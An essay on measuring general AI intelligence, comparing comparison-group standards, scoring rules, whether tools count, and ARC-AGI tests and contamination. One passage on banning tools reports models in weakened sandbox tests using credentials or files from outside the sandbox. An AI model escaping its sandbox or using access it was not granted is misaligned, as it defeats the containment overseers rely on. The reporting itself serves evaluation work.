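People often compensate for weaknesses, and so do AI systems. A manager with a poor memory keeps a diary, and a lawyer who reads slowly may rely on careful listening. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how users put whole collections of code or documents into a model's context window, so that its working memory substitutes for the long-term storage it lacks. If the system then completes the work, a rule that scores it at zero misleads an employer.

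Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fail when a task builds up days or weeks of material. Burnell and colleagues also expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complex social interactions. A high score in mathematics does not make up for either weakness.

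Both sides can be right, because tasks use abilities in different ways. Suppose one of a system's abilities works 90% of the time and another works 10% of the time, independently. If a task requires both, the system succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If either is enough, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The arithmetic mean, 0.5, matches neither probability. The geometric mean, 0.3, is the square root of 0.09, so it ranks systems correctly when every task needs both abilities, but it penalizes a weak ability too much when the other can replace it.

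The best rule therefore depends on how many real tasks are of each kind, and nobody has counted them. Hendrycks and colleagues use an average, but they compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits the minimum better. They recommend publishing the cognitive profile beside the total. Fourati also thinks no single number can capture general intelligence. With a profile, nobody has to guess how abilities combine, but a yes-or-no verdict still requires a minimum for each ability, or a rule about how many failures to allow.

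### Which people?

The AGI Score's standard, a "well-educated adult", is less precise than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short, since full marks for induction alone require a result in the top tenth of the population.

Burnell and colleagues set a lower and more definite bar, an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks involve knowledge that people usually gain by adulthood and through schooling. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reports, from 2022 US census data, that 9% of adults aged 25 and over had not finished high school and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. About 91% of these adults would therefore meet the bar, and about two in five of those who met it would have a bachelor's degree or higher.

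Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, use a different group for each task. Their five levels of performance are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

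Morris and colleagues called the fourth level "Virtuoso" until a revision in September 2025. A "skilled" person already has the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

This makes a large difference for uncommon skills. Suppose one adult in five reads music, those who do have a median score of 60 on a sight-reading test, and everyone else scores 0. The median for all adults is then 0, and a system that scores 30 is above at least 80% of them but still falls short of Competent, which requires 60. The next table shows the same effect on a more common skill, with invented results for a system that scores 62 on a probability test.

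| Bar | Score needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult with at least upper secondary education | 45 | Pass |
| Median graduate | 58 | Pass |
| Median of adults skilled in probability (Competent) | 70 | Fail |
| 90th percentile of skilled adults (Expert) | 88 | Fail |

Neither kind of comparison group is right for every purpose. An employer choosing a translator does not care whether the translator outperforms people who do not know the language. But no human matches skilled people in hundreds of fields, so requiring this for AGI asks for more than human-level generality.

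Morris and colleagues soften the requirement by applying it only to "most" cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be below the median of skilled adults on nearly half of them. In September 2023 they judged leading language models to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, and so classed the models as "Emerging AGI". Their rule allows large gaps, except in the ability to learn new skills. They consider this ability a prerequisite for generality, so a high score elsewhere should not make up for its absence.

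Testers cannot check whether a system meets the bar of "most" tasks without a list of tasks. *AGI Defined*, a summary of the proposal on the education site DeepLearning.AI, points out that the proposal provides neither a list nor a method for making one. The proposal also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose a graded scale. A system at level G.4 of that scale can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) counts five levels. These would let a tester record growing breadth before a system covers most of what people do.

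### Matching the median is not matching a person

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the sample median on all ten faculties can match at least 50% of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half of the people on all ten at once. The example below shows this with three people and three abilities, again using invented scores.

| | Memory | Reasoning | Social cognition |
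|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Carla | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Median | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System | 61 | 61 | 61 |

The system scores above the median on every ability, but it doesn't match any of the three people on all abilities, because each person has a score of 90. Each person also has a score of 40, so none of them reaches the median on every ability either.

A system that scores just above the median on each of ten faculties outscores, on all ten, only the people who are below every median. The share of people this describes depends on how strongly abilities correlate. If abilities were unrelated, it would be one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰), or about 0.1%. If everyone ranked the same on every faculty, it would be half. Suppose instead that each ability is the sum of a general component G, which a person brings to every task, and a component Eᵢ specific to that faculty,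 all independent and with the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.5. A person is below the median on all ten when G + Eᵢ is below zero for every faculty, which means that −G is greater than all ten values of Eᵢ. Each of these eleven quantities is equally likely to be the greatest, so this happens for one person in eleven, or about 9%.

By the same reasoning, only about 9% of people would be above the median on all ten faculties, so a rule that seems to require only ordinary ability would fail most people. The 99th percentile better supports the claim that a system can match almost anyone. At most 1% of people are above it on any one faculty, so at most 10% are above it on at least one of the ten. A system that reaches it on every faculty therefore matches at least 90% of people on all ten.

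A tester could measure the share of people in a sample whom the system equals or beats on all ten faculties. This share can't be calculated from ten separate medians. The same people would have to complete all ten sets of tasks, which takes longer and makes a large, representative sample harder to recruit.

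## Should tools, search and retrieval count towards the score?

The tester decides whether people in a human baseline must answer from memory or may use a notebook, a calculator or a browser. This choice matters even more for an AI system, because engineers can connect a model to almost anything. Marten, the invented system, scored 70 on long-term memory with its tools and 20 without them. The adult median is 65, so Marten passes only if its file of notes counts as part of the system.

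### The case for leaving tools out

Hendrycks and colleagues count search, along with long context windows, among the workarounds they call "capability contortions". Developers use retrieval to make up for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides both that weakness and, more seriously in their view, the model's lack of any lasting memory of its own experience. A search engine can find the date of the Congress of Vienna, but finding what a client said on the telephone last Tuesday requires access to private documents in which somebody wrote the conversation down. Even with such access, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that looking up entries in a database can replace a memory that lets a model connect its experiences and learn from them.

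A hidden weakness matters even when the answers are correct, because the workaround may fail on other tasks. A test of public facts could rank a system with a poor memory and a search engine above one with a good memory, though the second might do better on a job that lasted a month. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is likely to arrive.

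This argument is less convincing for public facts. A historian who checks a date is being careful, and an employer would probably prefer a system that checks to one that relies on memory. Looking something up is a contortion only if it fails where remembering would have worked.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to added parts that only partly substitute for an ability, not to added parts in general. They suggest that long-term memory could itself be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

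### Which tests bar tools

The appendices to their paper set the rules test by test. The table lists every test with an explicit rule on outside tools.

| Test | Points available | Rule | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | Tools off | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Tools off | 2 |
| Working memory for text | 2 | Tools off | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | Tools off, new session | 0 |
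| Avoiding false statements | 4 | Tools off | 0 |
| Current affairs | 1 | Search on | 0 or 1 |

Tools are not allowed for 20 of the 100 points, and GPT-5 earned 6 of those. It lost the other 14 on the two memory tests, where notes and a search engine would help most. Allowing these tools on the memory tests could therefore raise its total from 57% to at most 71%.

To earn the four points for avoiding false statements, a system working without search must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. Search is allowed for current affairs, where one question is whether Microsoft is worth more than five trillion dollars. A model whose training ended months ago could not answer this from its training data. But with search on, the test no longer measures the system's own knowledge.

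The ban on search probably makes little difference to the testing of long-term storage. In one task, the tester introduces several fictional people, each with a name, an age, an occupation and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks who the botanist is, which a web search couldn't answer. The requirement to start a new session matters more, because it empties the context window. But it is unclear from the appendices whether a product may keep a file of notes between sessions. The file could count as an outside tool, which the rules forbid, or as the system's memory, which the test is meant to measure.

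The appendices give no rule on tools for the remaining 79 points, including those for competition algebra and calculus, where a code interpreter could do much of the calculation. Two careful graders could therefore give the same system different scores if only one left the interpreter on.

### The case for scoring the whole system

Burnell and colleagues conclude the opposite. A score for the model alone does not describe what people will use, even when outsiders can see and separate a product's parts. Developers deploy the model with instructions, tools, ways of acting on its surroundings and sometimes the ability to call other AI systems.

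Two Anthropic products show how much a product can differ from its underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these safeguards block most biology research tasks and that Anthropic then answers with an older model, Opus 5. A model-only score would be the same for both products, even though a biologist using Fable would often get answers from Opus 5 instead of the model that was scored.

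Developers also have good reasons to test only part of a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of how the model behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. These tests help show what the model itself tends to do, even though the product may behave differently.

Burnell and colleagues have a further reason to allow tools, because their list of abilities includes tool use, which they place under generation. A person who cannot use a calculator lacks a useful skill, and a test without tools would not reveal that gap. Burnell and colleagues also ignore how a system does something, so Marten's file of notes can count as memory.

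Burnell and colleagues concede that tools can change what a test measures, as well as making the score depend on the harness. If a system can search the web during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search instead. They propose giving the people in the baseline the same tools, but offer no other general solution and want testers to consider the problem test by test.

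### One history test in four conditions

Suppose that Marten's factual knowledge test consists of 100 history questions. As before, Marten gets 78 right without tools and 95 with them, and search is the only tool that matters here. The median adult gets 50 right from memory and 90 with search. The 90 is the only new figure and, like the others, is invented.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
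| Marten | 78 | 95 |
| Median adult | 50 | 90 |

Marten leads by 28 points (78 to 50) when both answer history questions from memory, but by only 5 (95 to 90) when both can look things up. A museum that wanted a system to answer visitors' letters would care about the smaller lead, because its staff can search too.

The table also shows that search adds 17 points to Marten's score and 40 to the adult's, but Marten had less room to improve. Search removes 17 of Marten's 22 errors (77%) and 40 of the adult's 50 (80%), so by this measure the two use it about equally well.

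Marten's largest lead, 45 points, comes from comparing its score with search (95) to the human score without it (50). Of those points, 28 come from memory and 17 from the search engine. This comparison is fair for a quiz in which only the machine can look things up, but it is a poor basis for claims about human-level memory or research. Comparing Marten's score without search (78) to the human score with it (90) is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an offline model or wait until they can search.

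Giving people and software the same search engine does not make the conditions equal. With 20 seconds a question, a person might read one page while the software reads ten, and the adult median could fall back towards 50. With a whole day for each question, both might score close to 100, and the test would no longer distinguish them. People also differ in how much they have practised with a tool. A fair test therefore also needs a time limit and some training with the tools.

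A tester who wants to measure memory without switching search off can use invented material. Both sides could study the history of an imaginary town and answer questions about it a week later. Searching the web wouldn't help, although notes would. The result would show how well each side learns and retains new facts, not how much history it already knows.

### Where does the system end?

Philosophers have argued over a similar boundary in people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address there, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. In their view, a process we would readily call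 cognitive if it happened inside the head should also count as cognitive when it happens outside.

They do not extend this to everything within reach. Otto always has the notebook with him, finds entries easily, trusts them without checking, and accepted each one as true at some earlier time. They consider it debatable whether the last of these conditions is necessary. They doubt that the internet would qualify for most people, but think some files on a person's own computer might.

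Under these conditions, Marten's notes belong to the system if Marten writes them itself and can use them in every task. The special note-taking set-up would not qualify, because engineers switched it on only for the memory tests. The web would usually fail as well, since strangers wrote its pages and a careful system shouldn't trust them automatically.

The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of mistaking things a mind is connected to for parts of that mind. A pianist cannot perform a sonata without a piano, but the piano is not part of the pianist. Similarly, a model's constant dependence on a search engine does not by itself make the search engine part of the model's intelligence. Without some further condition, the system would include every website it reads and perhaps the people who wrote them.

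Adams and Aizawa also point out that human memory has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list. This difference matters for a theory of the human mind, but much less to a tester who, like Burnell and colleagues, asks only how well the system keeps track of information.

A tester can use the conditions without deciding whether Otto's mind extends into his notebook. They give a workable distinction between what a system has made for itself and carries from task to task, and what somebody else supplies for a particular task. Some cases fall between the two. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model built custom tools while playing unfamiliar games. It seems right to credit the system with those tools, as we would credit a person who drew up a table during an exam. But if it needed a code interpreter to build them,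 somebody else would still have supplied the interpreter.

### One exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, gives an example of the gap between scores with and without tools. A web page of notes on Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The 7.9-point difference is a net gain of about 200 questions, equal to 18% of the number the model missed without tools.

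The gain from web access may look small because the designers wanted questions that "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval", a phrase quoted in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The gain would probably be larger on ordinary factual questions. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, but a tester would need to know whether the experts could search before comparing that figure with either of the model's scores.

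The gap also reflects more than search. In the run with tools, the model could search the web, open pages, write and run code, and call its tools from within programs. The harness condensed the model's input every 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and let the model use up to three million in total. Some of the 200 questions may have needed a calculation or more tokens. Separate runs with only search, only code and only the larger token allowance would show how much each contributed.

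Web access creates another difficulty because people discuss the exam online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss it and had another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript. If the tested model appeared to have taken an answer from such a source and a check confirmed it, Anthropic marked the answer wrong. These precautions matter because finding a published answer requires no knowledge of the subject and little research skill. But the score with tools still depends partly on how complete the list of blocked sites is.

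Tools can also change the gap between two models' scores. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published results, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. Mythos Preview leads it by 14.1 points without tools but by only 4.7 with them.

These gains are not enough to conclude that DeepSeek's model is better at using tools. It answered fewer questions without tools, so it had more left to gain, although it also gained a larger share of them, 30% against Mythos Preview's 18%. DeepSeek reported its own scores, and its model card did not describe the tools. They may have been better than Anthropic's, or DeepSeek may have done less to stop its model from finding published answers. Token limits also vary. LLM Reference lists another result on the same exam with a limit of one million tokens, a third of Mythos Preview's.

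A score with tools is even harder to interpret on its own. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's figures for the exam with tools, which are 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. We can't tell from these figures whether Fable's lead comes from more knowledge or better search. noze similarly argues that Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 63% with one adapter and 99% with another, each describe a complete system.

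What the exam tests depends on whether the model can use tools. Anthropic lists it under "Agentic search" in the contents of one of its system cards, next to a benchmark called BrowseComp, which makes sense when the model can browse. Without tools, the same questions test what a model knows and can work out. Testers will have to make the same choice about tools for newer versions of the exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original among its legacy evaluations and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

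### Three practical options

A tester can ban tools, give both sides the same ones, or report scores with and without them.

Banning tools is the best way to find out which ability a system lacks, but the tester has to enforce the ban. A sample question in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper asks for a person's birthday and adds "No searching", which a system could ignore if its search tool still worked. Disconnecting the tool is safer, but a system may still get around the restriction. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

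Outsiders who can't disconnect the tools in a commercial product can choose questions on which search is little help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A web search can't find that number for a new photograph. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Choosing such questions works less well for testing factual knowledge, because almost any fact worth asking about is online.

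Giving both sides the same tools is the best choice for a claim about human-level work. However, testers have to repeat the human baseline whenever the tools change substantially, which is expensive, and some abilities have no obvious equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI system generates an image directly, while a person often needs a drawing tool to show somebody a complicated mental image. If the tester bans drawing tools to make the test fair, the person can't produce the image.

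Reporting both scores is the best default when the tools can be switched off. Readers can then see how much the system depends on the tools and choose the score that suits their purpose. Reporting both roughly doubles the amount of testing for the AI system, and for the people too if the tester wants all four conditions. It also doesn't settle the verdict. Marten's memory scores of 70 and 20 fall on opposite sides of the adult median, so anyone who wants a yes or no must decide before the test which score will count.

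## Can a fixed set of tasks show that a system will cope with new ones?

Developers can give a system an ability it lacks through tools, which a tester can often disconnect, or through training, which nobody can undo before the test. A developer who knows that a test covers calculus can train a model on a million calculus problems. The model will then be good at calculus, but its score will be poor evidence of how it would handle a subject that nobody had prepared it for.

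### Buying a skill

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or adding training data. His example of built-in knowledge is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, relied on data from 45,000 years of play. It beat top players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

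Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of many game situations. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. Adding entries would increase its skill but not its ability to learn.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in AI systems. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for other things. A chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its engineers.

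### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formula has five main quantities:

- Scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that the tester chooses.
- Skill is how well the system performs a task after learning it.
- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already contains when it starts.
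- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, on the same scale as priors.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest solution to its training examples.

Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the intelligence score is the average over all the tasks in the scope, weighted by their values.

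Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that plays a new game well is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 100 of those bits, so their priors are 0.1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. One learner needs 300 bits of experience to reach the required skill, and the other needs 700 because it learns more slowly. Before multiplying by their equal skill, the first gets 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the second gets 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. The first is therefore twice as intelligent on this task, though both end up playing equally well.

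Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the five. In Chollet's example, a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that numbers above zero are true. The next number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. If the simplest rule had kept working, the task would have had a generalisation difficulty of zero and added nothing to the score.

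Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on finding the shortest programs. As a practical substitute, Chollet proposes giving unfamiliar tasks to systems with similar starting knowledge and comparing how much experience they need to reach the same level of skill.

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a system that arrived already knowing medicine, law and accountancy would get almost no credit for that knowledge, however useful it was. Chollet accepts this odd result because he considers skill and intelligence different things, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. This weaker claim is enough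 to justify including new tasks in a test.

### What the solver sees

Chollet turned the idea into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, a red object might move until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, including its height and width, with every cell correct.

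The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. The only prior knowledge they require is what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a solver cannot reuse the rule from the previous one.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1, but solvers often have to apply several rules in sequence or treat a shape as a symbol for something else. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2.

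ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. At release, the instructions to AI models began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The solver has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the aim and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the solver learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

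### Counting the moves

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI takes (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring penalizes systems that try everything until something works. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum score as 115%. The formula in ARC Prize's paper would allow 132%, because it caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, but the text beside the formula also gives 115%.

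In practice, the AI that needs 100 actions would score zero. To save money, the foundation ends a leaderboard run once the model has used five times as many actions as the human. This run would end after 50 actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

ARC Prize revised the rule soon after release. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported in March. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made scores depend partly on luck, because one bad early choice could greatly lower a player's score against such a strict baseline. By April the baseline was the "upper median". ARC Prize ranks the people who finished a level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the one with more actions if two are in the middle. It also raised the cap from 1.0, because a player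 who won easily on every level but one could still score below 100%.

Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 9, 12, 15 and 30 actions, and an AI takes 18. The AI's score would be (9/18)², or 25%, under the old rule and (12/18)², or 44%, under the new one.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that never finishes the last level can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average of the game scores.

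The blogger momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that the rule guarantees high human scores and is close to a pass-or-fail test of whether the AI matches the best human. The second complaint is too strong, especially since the revision, because an AI that takes one and a half times as many actions still gets 44%. The first has more merit. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The baseline also leaves out anyone who failed the level, so an ordinary player would probably score well below 100%.

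*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the rule counts only actions in the game, so it also ignores how much computation comes between them. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. A nearly perfect run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000, or some $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. OpenAI charges for more than electricity, so the prices are not strictly comparable, but a system can clearly be efficient in actions and very inefficient in other ways.

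### From under 1% to full marks

The latest scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026.

| Test | An early best score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that contest winners worked under resource limits. The two contest results are therefore not directly comparable with the later ones. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took about eight months. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 came close to 100% in September. These scores depend heavily on the harness.

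Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it repeated its statement from the launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

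A full score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can work out small, unfamiliar games in about as few actions as a typical person who completes them. That is a considerable achievement, and no model could do it in March. But it is much weaker evidence of how the system will do on the next kind of task. In July, GPT-5.6 had scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which use static puzzles, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, had 81.7% on the second test and 2.55% on the third. If the static puzzles measured learning in general, these models should have done far better at the games.

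Part of this gap is deliberate. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version of the test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test built around AI's current weaknesses will produce low scores at first, then a sharp rise when developers fix those weaknesses. The rise is real, but it exaggerates how much the systems have improved overall.

### Keeping the test new

Test designers usually guard against contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, by keeping some items private. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and another 55 that the foundation guards more closely for its competition. The semi-private games carry some risk of a leak, because testers have to send them to a model through the developer's own service.

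Held-out items stop a system from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on a huge number of similar tasks. In the method the foundation describes, a model invents new puzzles in the style of the test, solves them, and checks the solutions with a program. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The private puzzles may then be so close to the practice ones that the model hardly has to adapt.

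The foundation believes that this happened with the first two tests, by accident or design. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, but it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code. The trace is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material in training. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private puzzles, or how much that training raised its score.

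ARC-AGI-3 therefore has private games that differ in kind from the public ones. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, using a test close to Chollet's theory. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For instance, if each game needed a 400-line program and a single 350-line program could play both, the designers would probably have to remove one of the games.

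These precautions make practice less useful, but they can't rule it out. Developers have been able to study the public games since March and could have built thousands more like them. The foundation says it tries to discount systems prepared specifically for the test, but it can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model's training. Its ARC Prize Verified programme certifies scores on the hidden sets, and an independent academic panel audits the process. The panel is a useful check, particularly because the same announcement names five AI companies as new sponsors of the foundation.

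Rewording the tasks is an easier defence against memorised answers. In one GSM8K problem, the 75 boys in a family share $3,900 and each gets $52. A tester could change the family to 240 children, the ratio of boys to girls to 3 to 5, and the money to $4,500, so that 90 boys get $50 each. A model that had memorised the published answer would fail, but one that had memorised the method for this type of problem would still pass, so a good result on reworded items shows only that the system can handle small variations.

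Chollet proposes a stronger version for games. A developer trains an AI on one game, and an independent tester then gives it several related games that the developer has never seen. The score depends on how much practice the AI needs to play each one well. He warns against producing these games with a public program, as some video-game benchmarks do, because developers can run the same program to get unlimited training data.

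Testers can also specify the task without fixing the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, and write new questions whenever the old ones leak. But developers can still use a published description of the task to decide what to train their systems on.

### The case for known abilities

Testing a broad list of known abilities gives results that are easier to interpret than those from novel tasks. A score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that the system explored badly, misunderstood the aim or planned poorly. Designers and critics disagree about the cause of low scores. The designers meant the games to test reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. The designers reply that models with a handcrafted strategy solved some games from the same input. By contrast, if a profile of separate abilities shows a zero for long-term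 memory storage, a developer knows what to work on and an employer knows which tasks not to give the system.

Chollet would leave many of these known abilities out of a test of generality. He argues that reading and writing are acquired skills, which a system that learns efficiently should pick up easily. That may be true in principle, but a hospital can't use a system that could learn medicine and hasn't, and people who call a system generally intelligent usually mean that it can already do a lot.

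A more serious problem is that the puzzles are narrow. They leave out language by design, the player never has to persuade anyone, nothing changes while the player thinks, and success is never a matter of opinion. A specialised program can also make some progress on them. The best AI entry in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 was StochasticGoose, a system based on a small image-processing network, which scored 12.58%. That was far above what the leading general models scored at the full release, though the comparison is loose because the preview used different games.

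Chollet expected a program that solved ARC to be useful for a wide range of human tasks, partly because people's results on similar puzzles predict how well they do elsewhere. But his own argument about chess applies to ARC too, since chess skill goes with other abilities in people and turned out not to in machines. He called his expectation "highly speculative" and noted that nobody had yet established what ARC scores predict. Until researchers do, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is best read as a measure of how well a system learns small games.

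Lists have the opposite weakness, since developers can add the listed abilities to a system one at a time. A claim that a system is general therefore needs support from both kinds of test.

### Another meaning of "stability"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, question whether any fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence. They use "stability" for the assumption that one can. Their term refers to the tasks staying the same, whereas architectural stability requires the system to stay the same between tasks.

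They separate stability from two other assumptions, realism and generality. Realism holds that good results come from a real inner property called intelligence. Generality holds only that a system should do well across many tasks. They keep generality and reject realism and stability. If Q gives the probability of meeting each task t, and f(t) is a system's performance on it, then generality is the expected value of f(t) over Q. Stability replaces Q with a fixed set of tasks S and combines the scores on that set.

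In their example, three engineers design robots for handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo. Suppose it scores 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0.1 at polo. Its average on the fixed set of handball and badminton is 0.9. Its generality is 0.63 if all three sports are equally likely, and 0.5 if half of all matches are polo.

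Two things limit what the example shows. The engineer who aims for generality succeeds after optimising for all three sports, so that robot never meets a new one either. The answer also depends on Q, which nobody knows for real-world tasks. Dhar and colleagues ask testers only for a diverse and representative sample at the time of the test. That sample is also a fixed set until somebody replaces it, so their proposal amounts to renewing the tasks regularly.

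Their empirical evidence is that models' scores on the first two ARC tests do not track their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This counts against treating ARC scores as a measure of overall usefulness. But voters may reward a pleasant style, and few of them ask a chatbot to solve an unfamiliar puzzle, so the mismatch doesn't show that ARC fails to measure learning.

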